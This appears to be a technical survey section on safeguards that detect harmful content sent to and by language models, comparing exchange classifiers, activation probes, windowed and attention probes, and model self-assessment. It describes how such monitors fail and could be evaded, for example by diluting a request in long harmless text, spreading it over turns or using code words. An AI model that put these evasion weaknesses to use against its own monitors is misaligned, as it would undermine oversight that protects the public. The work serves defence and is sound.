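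Their comparison also shows that context does not make up for a weak classifier. Under one automated attack, two existing transcript classifiers would have had to refuse about 6% of harmless requests to stop every successful attempt, compared with at most 0.35% for three output classifiers. The classifiers differed in their underlying models and training as well as in what they read, so the result is weak evidence about the value of context by itself. Anthropic's comparison is a fairer test because both of its systems were trained on the same kind of constitution-based data.

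Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on ordinary requests in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven small and medium-sized open models and had another language model label the responses. The prompt's existing label matched the response's label in only 50.5% of cases, mostly because the models answered supposedly malicious prompts safely. Some of the mismatch arose because two of the four sources used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions, not a request for something harmful. But the outcome also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A classifier that sees only the prompt therefore cannot determine whether the response will be harmful.

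Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with responses, then tested them with and without the response. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most harmful cases with few false alarms. Random scores would get about 0.04 on this data. Four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the prompt alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the response. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, went from 0.05 to 0.89. A classifier trained specifically on prompts might have narrowed these gaps.

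The classifiers reached roughly 85 to 95% of their full score after the first 30% of the response, which supports checking a response while the model is still writing it. But every conversation had only one turn, and an attacker who knew about the checks could open with harmless text. The experiment also didn't test a classifier on the response without the prompt, which is the most important comparison for disguised outputs.

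Even an exchange classifier reads only one conversation. *LLM Censorship* describes attackers who collect several permissible answers and combine them into something impermissible. If they ask for each part in a separate conversation, every exchange may be harmless by itself.

### Context and activations are separate remedies

An exchange classifier solves the problem of missing context by giving a second language model more text to read. It does not use the protected model's activations.

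A detector that reads activations has the context of a conversation only if the model producing those activations has processed the whole conversation. The 2025 output classifier, for example, had a value head that computed a harm score from a language model's internal state, much as a linear probe does. But that language model was the classifier itself, which did not receive the prompt, so its internal state contained nothing about the prompt.

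| Detector | What it reads | Has the prompt when judging the response? | Needs a second language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 input classifier | Text of the prompt | Does not judge the response | Yes |
| 2025 output classifier | Text of the response | No | Yes |
| Exchange classifier | Text of both | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe on the protected model | Activations | Yes, through the activations | No |

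The protected model must process the conversation to answer it, and its attention layers carry information from the prompt into the response. The vector for "flavouring" in a coded answer can therefore differ from the vector for the same word in a recipe. A probe that reads this vector uses the context without processing the prompt itself, and needs almost no extra compute. It may also avoid some of the difficulty of decoding, because the model must decode at least part of a disguised question to answer it correctly.

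A linear probe can still miss the hidden meaning if the activations represent it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out, or along a direction that the probe did not learn to use from its training examples. Unlike a linear probe, an exchange classifier is a full language model, so it can make several steps of inference from the text.

Filters can miss harmful requests in long inputs even when the attacker doesn't disguise them. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. It gave the harmful requests in the long prompts high scores, but the low scores of the surrounding code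 brought the average down. Another version of the probe used the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the probe that averaged everything.

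## How a linear probe scores a response as it is written

A probe on the protected model produces a score at every token, and its developers have to choose how to combine those scores into one decision. Averaging over the whole text hides a short harmful passage, while acting on the highest single score causes false alarms. The probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published in January 2026 averages over short stretches of text and flags the exchange as soon as one of those averages is high enough. It runs while the model is writing, so it can stop a response partway through. For this to work, the probe must give low scores to a harmless opening even when the response later turns harmful, and most of the design is meant to achieve this.

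### A weighted sum across all layers

By the time the model has processed token number *t*, each of its layers has computed an activation vector for that token. The probe joins these vectors end to end into one long vector, ψₜ, and computes a logit from it:

*zₜ = W · ψₜ + b*

Here *W* · ψₜ is the weighted sum, with one learned weight in *W* for each number in ψₜ, and *b* is the learned constant. The sigmoid function, written σ, then converts the logit into a probability of harm:

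*σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

The same *W* and *b* apply at every token.

Joining the vectors gives the same result as computing a separate weighted sum for each layer and adding up the sums, provided that training sets all the weights together. It also lets the probe compare layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so a probe on a single layer reads only the running total. A probe on several layers can isolate one layer's update by applying a set of weights to that layer's vector and the negatives of those weights to the previous layer's vector, which cancels the part the two vectors share.

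The vector at a token depends on the whole conversation up to that point and on nothing after it. The probe's logit for that token therefore doesn't change as the response grows, so the system computes it only once.

### Smoothing out a lone spike

Single tokens sometimes have misleading activations. In a streaming system one false spike ends the response, and a response of 600 tokens has 600 chances to produce one. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replace each logit with the mean of the latest *M* logits:

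*sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M*

They set the window *M* to 16 tokens, roughly a dozen English words.

When the probe is in use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average. This is a running score that the system updates at each token:

*eₜ = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · eₜ₋₁*

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token counts. Older tokens never drop out completely, but their influence is multiplied by 1 − α at every step. The system has to store only one number between tokens, instead of the latest 16 that a window requires. The researchers did not try the moving average in training because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

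The table applies both methods to seven invented logits, with a window of four and a starting value of 0 for the moving averages.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | −4 | −3 | −5 | 6 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| Mean of the latest four | | | | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −3.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.25 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −2.2 |

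Suppose the system stops a response when its score rises above zero. If the score were the raw logit, the system would stop this response at the fourth token. The window mean never rises above −1.25, so the response continues when the mean is the score. If tokens five to seven had also scored 6, the mean would have reached 6 by the seventh token and the system would have stopped the response.

The moving average gives the newest token more influence than a window does, so the choice of α matters. The lone spike still gets through at 0.5 but not at 0.25. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used 0.5 for their earlier probe, but they averaged probabilities instead of logits, which limits how far one extreme token can move the score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not give the value for the 2026 probe, so a developer who copies the design has to find one by experiment. They used a moving average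 in their tests, so their results already include any loss from training with one kind of smoothing and running with another.

Smoothing also delays the stop. Suppose the logits are steady at −4 and jump to 4 when the harmful content begins. A 16-token mean first rises above zero at the ninth harmful token, when the user may have already read about seven words of the harmful content. With α at 0.5, the moving average rises above zero at the second harmful token. Seven words are unlikely to contain much of a synthesis route, so the longer delay seems acceptable if it reduces false alarms, though seven words could contain a short answer such as the name of a chemical.

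### One label for a whole exchange

Each exchange in the training data has a single label for whether it contains harmful content anywhere, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, including tokens that come before any harmful content.

Two exchanges can open identically, with a harmless question about laboratory equipment and the start of a harmless answer. Suppose one response goes on to explain how to make a weapon, so its label is 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. If training applies each label to every token, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The opening's activations are the same in both, so the probe must give it the same score both times. The best score for fitting both labels is a probability of 0.5, even though the text is harmless. With real data, the score would depend on how often such an opening leads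 to harm, so a probe trained on many harmful examples would learn to score harmless openings too high.

The researchers solve this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. For an exchange with *T* tokens and label *y*, the loss is

*loss = sum over t from M to T of qₜ · BCE(y, σ(sₜ))*

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss from the section on training data, and qₜ is the share of the loss that falls on position *t*:

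*qₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / (sum over all positions j of exp(sⱼ / τ))*

This formula, called a softmax, turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. The sum starts at position *M* because earlier positions lack a full window. For a training exchange shorter than *M* tokens, the researchers average the logits of all its tokens and make a single prediction.

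For example, suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −4, −1 and 3, and the temperature is 1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed logit | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| Probability of harm | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.953 |
| Share of the loss | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.981 |
| BCE if the exchange is harmful | 4.02 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| BCE if the exchange is harmless | 0.02 | 0.31 | 3.05 |

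If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.075. A plain average of the three positions would be 1.79, with three-quarters of that coming from the first position. Training on the plain average would therefore push the first score up, although a low score may have been correct for that part of the text. Training on the weighted loss would change very little, because the probe already gave a high score where the harm appeared.

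If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0, compared with 1.13 for the plain average, because two correct scores do little to offset one confident false alarm. This weighting suits a streaming system, in which a single flag blocks everything that follows.

The loss also removes the conflict over the shared opening. Reduce each of the two exchanges to two positions, the opening and the continuation. Let the harmful continuation score 3 and the harmless one −4, and compare two possible scores for the opening:

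| Score for the shared opening | Plain average, both exchanges added | Weighted loss, both exchanges added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a probability of 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| −4 (a probability of 0.018) | 2.05 | 0.07 |

An undecided score for the opening gives the lower loss when the loss is a plain average, but a low score gives a much lower loss when the loss is weighted. In the harmful exchange, an opening with a score of −4 gets less than a thousandth of the weight because the continuation scores so much higher. In the harmless exchange, a low score for the opening is correct.

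Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain this by noting that positions with negative logits get negligible weight. More exactly, a position gets negligible weight when another position in the same exchange scores much higher. The weights add up to 1, so if a probe misses the harm and scores every position of a harmful exchange at −4, all positions get equal weight. The loss is then 4.02, and training pushes every score up, including those for the harmless opening. This is probably common early in training, before the probe can tell the parts of an exchange apart. Training on harmless exchanges with similar openings pushes the opening's scores back down, and once the harmful part scores slightly higher than the rest, its weight in the loss grows.

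The temperature controls how the loss is divided among positions. Near zero, almost all of the loss falls on the highest-scoring position, and at very high values every position counts equally, as in the plain average. In the three-position example, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 changes the shares to about 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59. The researchers used a temperature of 1.

The shares depend on the logit itself, not on its distance from zero. Both would emphasise confident scores, but if the distance were used, the score of −4 in the three-position example would get a 71% share, and the loss for a harmful exchange would rise to 2.9. Training would then mainly penalise the probe for correctly and confidently scoring the text so far as harmless.

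Two other losses take a more direct approach. The first uses the highest probability so far as the prediction for the whole exchange. This matches how the system works in use, where one high score is final, but each training step then adjusts the probe only through the highest-scoring position. Early on, that position may have come out highest by chance. The second is a gradual version, in which the prediction at each token is

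*(1 − ω) · current probability + ω · highest probability so far*

and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Sharma and colleagues had used this for their output classifier in 2025. On the probe, the weighted loss with smoothing did better than either.

### How it did on stored attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of their dataset of exchanges. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. To keep the test separate from the training, they included only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier.

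A language model graded each complete response against a list of details a harmful answer would contain, and further filters removed refusals. An attack counted as a success if the response was harmful and the probe did not flag it at any point. Each detector in the comparison used the threshold at which it flagged 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. If that is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, it comes to roughly 100 harmful responses. The researchers acknowledge that the true rate may be higher, because a flag counted as a successful defence even if it came after the harmful part. In the 2025 system, flags that came too late left harmful text in about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts. That was a different detector tested on different attacks, but a similar rate here would add substantially to the 1.4%.

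The researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers, which were separate language models fine-tuned on data from the same kind of constitution. The larger was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was an internal model about a third of that size. The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This is a strong result for a single weighted sum. The probe could be so simple because it read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either classifier, which had already done most of the processing needed to understand the text.

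They also changed one part of the design at a time:

| Part of the design | Versions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and weighted loss | Both, either one, neither | Both together were best, and neither was worst |
| Window size | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens | Best at about 16, worse at both extremes |
| Layers | All, every second, every fourth | All layers were best, at about 1.4% |

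*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of that month's research, estimates that removing either smoothing or the weighted loss roughly triples the number of successful attacks. On that estimate, a probe with only one of the two would let through around 4% of attacks. Both techniques improve results solely by changing how developers use the probe's scores, in training and afterwards, without changing what the probe can read or adding weights to it.

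A long window can hide a short harmful passage, just as an average over the whole text can. Suppose a harmful passage lasts eight tokens with logits of 4, and the surrounding text has logits of −4. The highest mean is 4 with a window of eight tokens, 0 with 16, and −2 with 32. But shortening the window lets through more false spikes, so the best length depends on how long harmful passages tend to be. Sixteen tokens suited detailed answers about weapons, but might not suit a harm that takes only a few words to express.

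The result for layers suggests that information about harm is spread across many of the model's layers. But a probe on every fourth layer also has only a quarter as many weights as a probe on every layer. The difference in weights could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The researchers compared the versions on the same exchanges they used to measure the best rate, so the 1.4% may be slightly optimistic. This effect is probably small because they compared few versions on many exchanges.

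The choice of exchanges limits what the test can show. The researchers cut off every exchange at 20,000 tokens, which leaves out the very long inputs that Kramár and colleagues found hardest for probes. Other models probably wrote many of the responses, since the campaigns that preceded the probe in the same paper targeted Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 would then have produced the activations while reading these responses, whereas in use the probe reads the activations of a model writing its own answer.

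Most importantly, the attacks had been collected beforehand, so no attacker had seen an attempt fail against this probe and changed the wording. An attacker who can do that may find text that draws a harmful answer from the model while keeping the weighted sum low. The comparison with external classifiers may also favour the probe, if the red-teamers had been looking for ways past text classifiers. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes like theirs might do relatively worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, in part because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. The 1.4% therefore measures how well the probe recognises existing attacks, not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

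### When the extra weights pay off

A probe that reads every layer has many more weights to learn than a single-layer probe, so it should need more labelled examples. Wu and Wei (2026) measured how many in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Wei also worked on the original probe. They rebuilt that probe on 20 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained it on between 32 and a million labelled examples. The probe's score for a text was the highest of the text's smoothed token scores. For comparison, they trained a simple probe that reads only the last token at one layer. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the simple probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352, 28 times as many.

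Wu and Wei wrote six new datasets because probes scored almost perfectly on many existing ones after training on a few dozen examples. Each dataset consists of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first request asks which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and the second asks the same about stage money. Other datasets put such requests inside jailbreak templates or in documents that an AI agent reads, and one contains true and false statements of fact.

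The measure of error was 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that guesses has an error of 0.5 and a perfect one has an error of 0. With enough labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the size of the monitored model. For the all-layer probe on true and false statements, with models of the Qwen2.5 family, Wu and Wei fitted

*floor = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)*

*error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D · √N)*

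where *N* is the number of parameters in billions and *D* is the number of labels. Each doubling of the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formulas give a floor of about 0.098. The error is about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, after which more labels hardly help. Larger models also level off sooner. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the largest needed 240.

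This fits the finding that three-quarters of Anthropic's dataset did not improve the probe on Claude Sonnet 4. That probe may have reached the lowest error rate it can achieve with its current setup. If so, more examples of the same kind would not help, and its developers would need a different design, a more capable model to read from, or examples of harms that the dataset does not cover.

The simple probe sometimes did better than the all-layer probe. On the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the all-layer probe had the lower error only with more than about 9,100 labels. Wu and Wei then drew 200 combinations of model, dataset and number of labels at random, and the all-layer probe had the lowest error, or came within 0.005 of it, in 61% of them. A constitution makes labels easy to produce, so its users will usually have enough for the all-layer probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues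 used 70,000 prompts in 2025, well above 9,100. A developer who has only a few hundred real cases of a new kind of misuse might do better with the simple probe.

These experiments are weaker evidence of how the probe would perform in a deployed system. The simple probe uses different layers and different tokens from the all-layer probe, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at low false positive rates. And the monitored models were base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

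### The cost per token

At each token, the probe multiplies every number in ψₜ by its weight and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per number, so probing a model with *L* layers and vectors of *d* numbers takes 2 · *L* · *d* operations per token. An external classifier with *P* parameters takes about 2 · *P* operations per token, since it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

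Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimated that the probe needs 377,000 operations, against 8 billion for an external classifier. They used two open models from Google for the estimate, with Gemma 3 27B, which has 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, as the protected model and Gemma 3 4B as the external classifier. By these figures, the external classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

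The dimensions are wrong, however. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, according to *Gemma explained*, a guide from Google (Ji, 2025). The 46 layers probably belong to the previous version, Gemma 2 27B. That model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists 46 layers and vectors of 4,608 numbers. The file also lists 32 attention heads of 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, which may explain the other figure.

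| | Layers | Numbers per vector | Probe operations per token | Times cheaper than a 4-billion-parameter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 46 | 4,096 | 377,000 | 21,000 |
| Corrected | 62 | 5,376 | 667,000 | 12,000 |

The correction raises the probe's operation count by 77% but doesn't change the conclusion. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.001%. In Anthropic's 2025 sample, the prompt and response together averaged 19,930 tokens. The probe would need about 13 billion operations to score all of them, which the external classifier would use up on its first two tokens. The estimate for the external classifier is also low, because it leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the conversation.

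A probe needs less computation than an external classifier and produces its score sooner. An external classifier can start processing a token only after the protected model has produced it, so its score arrives at least one pass through the classifier later. The probe can compute its score while the protected model is still generating the next token.

A probe can use activations efficiently only where the model has just computed them. At two bytes per number, Gemma 3 27B's activations take up about 0.67 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens. While developing their probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that moving activations out of the processors' fast memory was far less efficient than computing them again. They therefore reran the language model during training and fitted several versions of the probe to the same activations before discarding them.

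## Other ways to reuse the model's own computation

The all-layer probe takes almost no compute to run, but it can only compute a weighted sum. Developers have also tried detectors that use the protected model more heavily, by having it read an extra question or by running a modified copy of one layer. Google DeepMind kept using small probes but changed how they combine individual tokens' scores. In October 2026, Anthropic described a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after it has replied, without a separate detector.

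### An appended question and a retrained layer

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared four detectors built on a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. All four read only the user's prompt. Prompts make up most of the text that a deployed model processes, so saving computation there matters most. A prompt classifier also reads the same text as the protected model, so the two can easily share computation.

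The mean probe averages the activation vectors of all the tokens in the prompt and computes one weighted sum from that average. The moving-average probe applies the same weights to each token separately to get a score per token, and the prompt's score is the highest value that the moving average of those token scores reaches.

The suffix probe requires the system to append extra text to the prompt. This text consists of a question about whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm, a warning that the harmful part may be hidden in fiction or behind code words (such as "cake recipe" for "anthrax"), and the opening words of an answer, "The dialog was". The probe reads the activations at the last of these words. To continue the sentence correctly, the model must have gathered the relevant information from the whole prompt at that position, so a single vector may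 contain what the other probes have to collect from thousands of vectors.

The fourth detector is a copy of the model's final layer, which the researchers fine-tuned to complete the same sentence with "harmful" or "not". The protected model runs the prompt and the suffix through its earlier layers, and the copy replaces the final layer only for the classification. Replies to users come from the original layer, so the fine-tuning can't affect them. The copy can do more than a probe because it has its own attention and feed-forward steps.

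To compare the detectors, the researchers used log-space AUROC. Ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. False positive rates below 1%, the ones that matter in use, take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. Log-space AUROC uses a logarithmic axis and covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Divided by the width of the range, the area is an average true positive rate:

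*log-space AUROC = average true positive rate over log₁₀(false positive rate) from −3 to −1*

The choice of axis can change which detector wins. Take two invented detectors with constant true positive rates within each stretch:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught at false positive rates of 0.1% to 1% | 60% | 40% |
| Attacks caught at false positive rates of 1% to 10% | 80% | 85% |
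| Average on an ordinary axis | 78% | 81% |
| Average on a logarithmic axis | 70% | 62.5% |

Detector B scores higher on the ordinary axis, but A is better for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. The researchers didn't report the true positive rate at a single false positive rate because they found it too noisy. With 5,000 harmless test prompts, for example, the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% would depend on only the five highest-scoring prompts.

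The harmful test data included about 4,000 dangerous biology questions that the researchers had disguised with a mixture of techniques, some of them absent from the training data. Human red-teamers had written the other 2,500 prompts against earlier classifiers. The researchers kept only the red-team prompts whose responses an output classifier had judged harmful, so this set is missing any attack that fooled that classifier. The harmless data included many prompts that merely look dangerous, so false positive rates on it should be higher than in ordinary use.

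The last two columns of the table give computation as a share of what the protected model uses. The last column compares each detector with separate language models of several sizes, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same data.

| Detector | What it reads | Added computation | Size of separate classifier with similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | Average over the prompt | 0.1% | Below 0.6% |
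| Moving-average probe | Each token in turn | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | Last token of the added text | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained final layer | Whole prompt and the added text | 4.25% | About 25% |

Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so the figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative. The first is a generous estimate, since the operation count for the all-layer probe on Gemma came to about 0.001%. The second is presumably 3% for the suffix plus 1.25% for the additional layer. The suffix is about 95 words long whatever the length of the prompt, so it adds proportionally more computation to a short question than to a long document. Processing it also delays the reply slightly.

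Of the four, the moving-average probe best balances performance against added computation. It did about as well as the suffix probe with a thirtieth of the added computation, and far better than the mean probe with the same weights. The retrained layer did best overall and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needs about six times as much computation. Retraining more layers, up to the last 16, did not clearly improve performance.

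On text similar to the training data, the retrained layer had a much higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. A developer who used this loss to choose between them would have rejected the better detector. The researchers think the large model underneath helps the retrained layer detect unfamiliar attacks. However, they trained the small classifiers on relatively little data, and they caution that longer training might narrow the gap.

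### Short attacks in long prompts

The mean probe did badly because a weighted sum of averaged vectors equals the average of the tokens' own weighted sums. Suppose a prompt has *n* tokens, of which *k* are harmful with a logit of 6, and all the others have a logit of −2. The score is

*mean score = (6k − 2(n − k)) / n*

which is positive only if more than a quarter of the prompt is harmful. Fifty harmful tokens in a prompt of 100 give a score of 2. The same fifty in a prompt of 10,000 give −1.96, almost the same as if they were absent. An attacker can therefore hide a request from the mean probe by pasting in a lot of harmless text.

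A detector that uses the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally pushing the running score over the threshold. A harmless prompt of 600 tokens would then cause a false alarm 0.06% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would cause one 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they tested linear probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The averaging version missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, and the moving-average version raised too many false alarms.

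One remedy is to train on long prompts. The researchers built these from whole code repositories, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Training became 22 times as expensive, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### Windows and maxima in the Gemini probes

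The Gemini probes read activations from a single layer halfway through the model and classify whether a prompt is a request for help with a cyberattack. The more elaborate probes are nonlinear. They first pass each token's activation vector through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which produces a shorter vector *yⱼ* for token *j*.

An attention probe, which other researchers had introduced earlier, then takes an average in which some tokens count more than others:

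*score = (sum over j of exp(q · yⱼ) · (v · yⱼ)) / (sum over j of exp(q · yⱼ))*

Training sets *v*, which determines how harmful a token looks, and *q*, which determines how much the token counts. The probe has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their scores. This probe's softmax is part of the score, unlike the one in the all-layer probe's weighted loss, which affects only training.

Learned weights delay dilution but don't prevent it. If *q* · *yⱼ* is 8 for each of 50 harmful tokens and 0 for all the rest, each harmful token counts about 3,000 times as much as a harmless one. The harmful passage then gets 99% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 13% in a prompt of a million. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. It therefore flagged too little on long prompts, although Kramár and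 colleagues describe its weakness there as flagging too much.

In their first new design, MultiMax, each head takes the highest value of *v* · *yⱼ* anywhere in the prompt instead of an average, and the probe adds up these maxima. Harmless text cannot dilute a maximum, and a probe trained this way missed only 0.4% of long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. When the researchers trained a probe with the softmax average and then switched it to the maximum, it flagged 44% of those harmless prompts.

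For further experiments, they chose a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average separately within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A harmful passage then shares weight with at most a few neighbouring tokens, however long the prompt is, and one odd token is less likely to get a prompt flagged. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was not trained on any long prompts. The attention probe that was trained on long prompts missed 1.3% and flagged 1.2%.

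The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to search for probe designs. AlphaEvolve has a language model rewrite a program repeatedly, tests each version, and gives the model the best ones as examples for the next round. Starting from the attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and roughly halved that probe's error. Early in the search, it arrived at a version of MultiMax on its own. The final design scales each token's values by a learned factor and uses both the highest and the lowest value in the prompt.

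On the overall test, AlphaEvolve's final design was statistically indistinguishable from the researchers' hand-built one. The comparison somewhat favours AlphaEvolve, because its search feedback included some of the long-prompt data that the researchers otherwise kept for testing. They retrained the design before the final test, and it also did well on a different model with different data, which they take as a sign that the leak did little harm. But the plain attention probe, which fails on long prompts, did equally well on that other data, so the result is only weak evidence that the leak didn't inflate the design's performance on long prompts.

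The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a separate classifier. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Type of prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Ten-token windows | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed: short | 8.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Attacks missed: long | 6.1 | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
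| Attacks missed: over several turns | 13.5 | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 32.1 |
| Attacks missed: known jailbreaks | 8.7 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Attacks missed: rewritten as a story | 20.7 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 27.6 |
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 14.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| False alarms: long harmless code | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
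| Weighted error over all tests | 2.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Compared with the attention probe, the windows reduce missed attacks in long prompts from 88% to 3%, but they make almost no difference for known jailbreaks or for attacks rewritten as stories. In the multi-turn attacks, the user starts with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious only after several turns. The probe with ten-token windows missed about twice as many of these as the language model did. One likely reason is that only 41 of the roughly 3,200 training prompts were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a good design has to be combined with varied training data.

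Some of the differences are based on few examples. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test of 231 prompts, of which the windowed probe would have missed 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have missed 14. The researchers report wide error bars and decline to recommend a single design.

The overall ranking also depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. In the weighted error, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and a missed attack counts two and a half times as much as a false alarm on a security question. Under these weights, the language model does slightly better than the windowed probe but costs over 10,000 times as much to run. In an earlier version, where missed attacks counted only a fifth as much, the probe did better, with a weighted error of 0.9% against the language model's 1.3%, because its operators could raise the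 threshold to suit those weights. At that threshold, it missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories. A cheap probe therefore matches a language model only for particular weights and kinds of attack.

A smaller experiment on an open model has a similar limitation. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe, a six-layer neural network, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, far more than a linear probe but only about 0.16% as many as Llama. On the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark its F1 score was 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails the probe scored 82.7%, WildGuard 84.4%, and the best separate model 89.9%. The probe had an advantage because Khatri and colleagues trained it on examples from each benchmark. They took the other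 models' scores from earlier papers. The probe's best result, 99.1% on WildJailbreak, covers only plain requests, because the researchers left out the dataset's adversarial prompts.

Neither the 2025 Anthropic study nor the Gemini study tested a probe that reads every layer, and both used probes to classify prompts rather than replies. It is therefore unknown whether ten-token windows or a small neural network would improve the all-layer probe, or whether that probe would stay accurate on a million tokens of code.

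### Asking the model after it has replied

A probe reads activations that the model computed for another purpose. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, give the model a second task instead. After each of Claude's replies, Anthropic's system appends a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then writes an assessment that records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

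Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *What are KV caches really?* (Lockwood, 2026) divides a chatbot's work into two steps. Prefill runs the user's text through the model, which causes the pause before the reply, and decode produces the reply. During both steps, the model stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer in the KV cache, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. A separate language model has to prefill the whole conversation before judging it, whereas a model doing self-assessment can reuse its cache and process only the instruction and the few tokens of its answer.

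凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's post, reports under 2% added computation in real traffic and an output of about ten tokens. Ten tokens are too few for a sentence of explanation, so that figure probably covers only the coded fields. The added computation is far more than a linear probe requires but well below the 23.7% that Anthropic's first pair of classifiers added.

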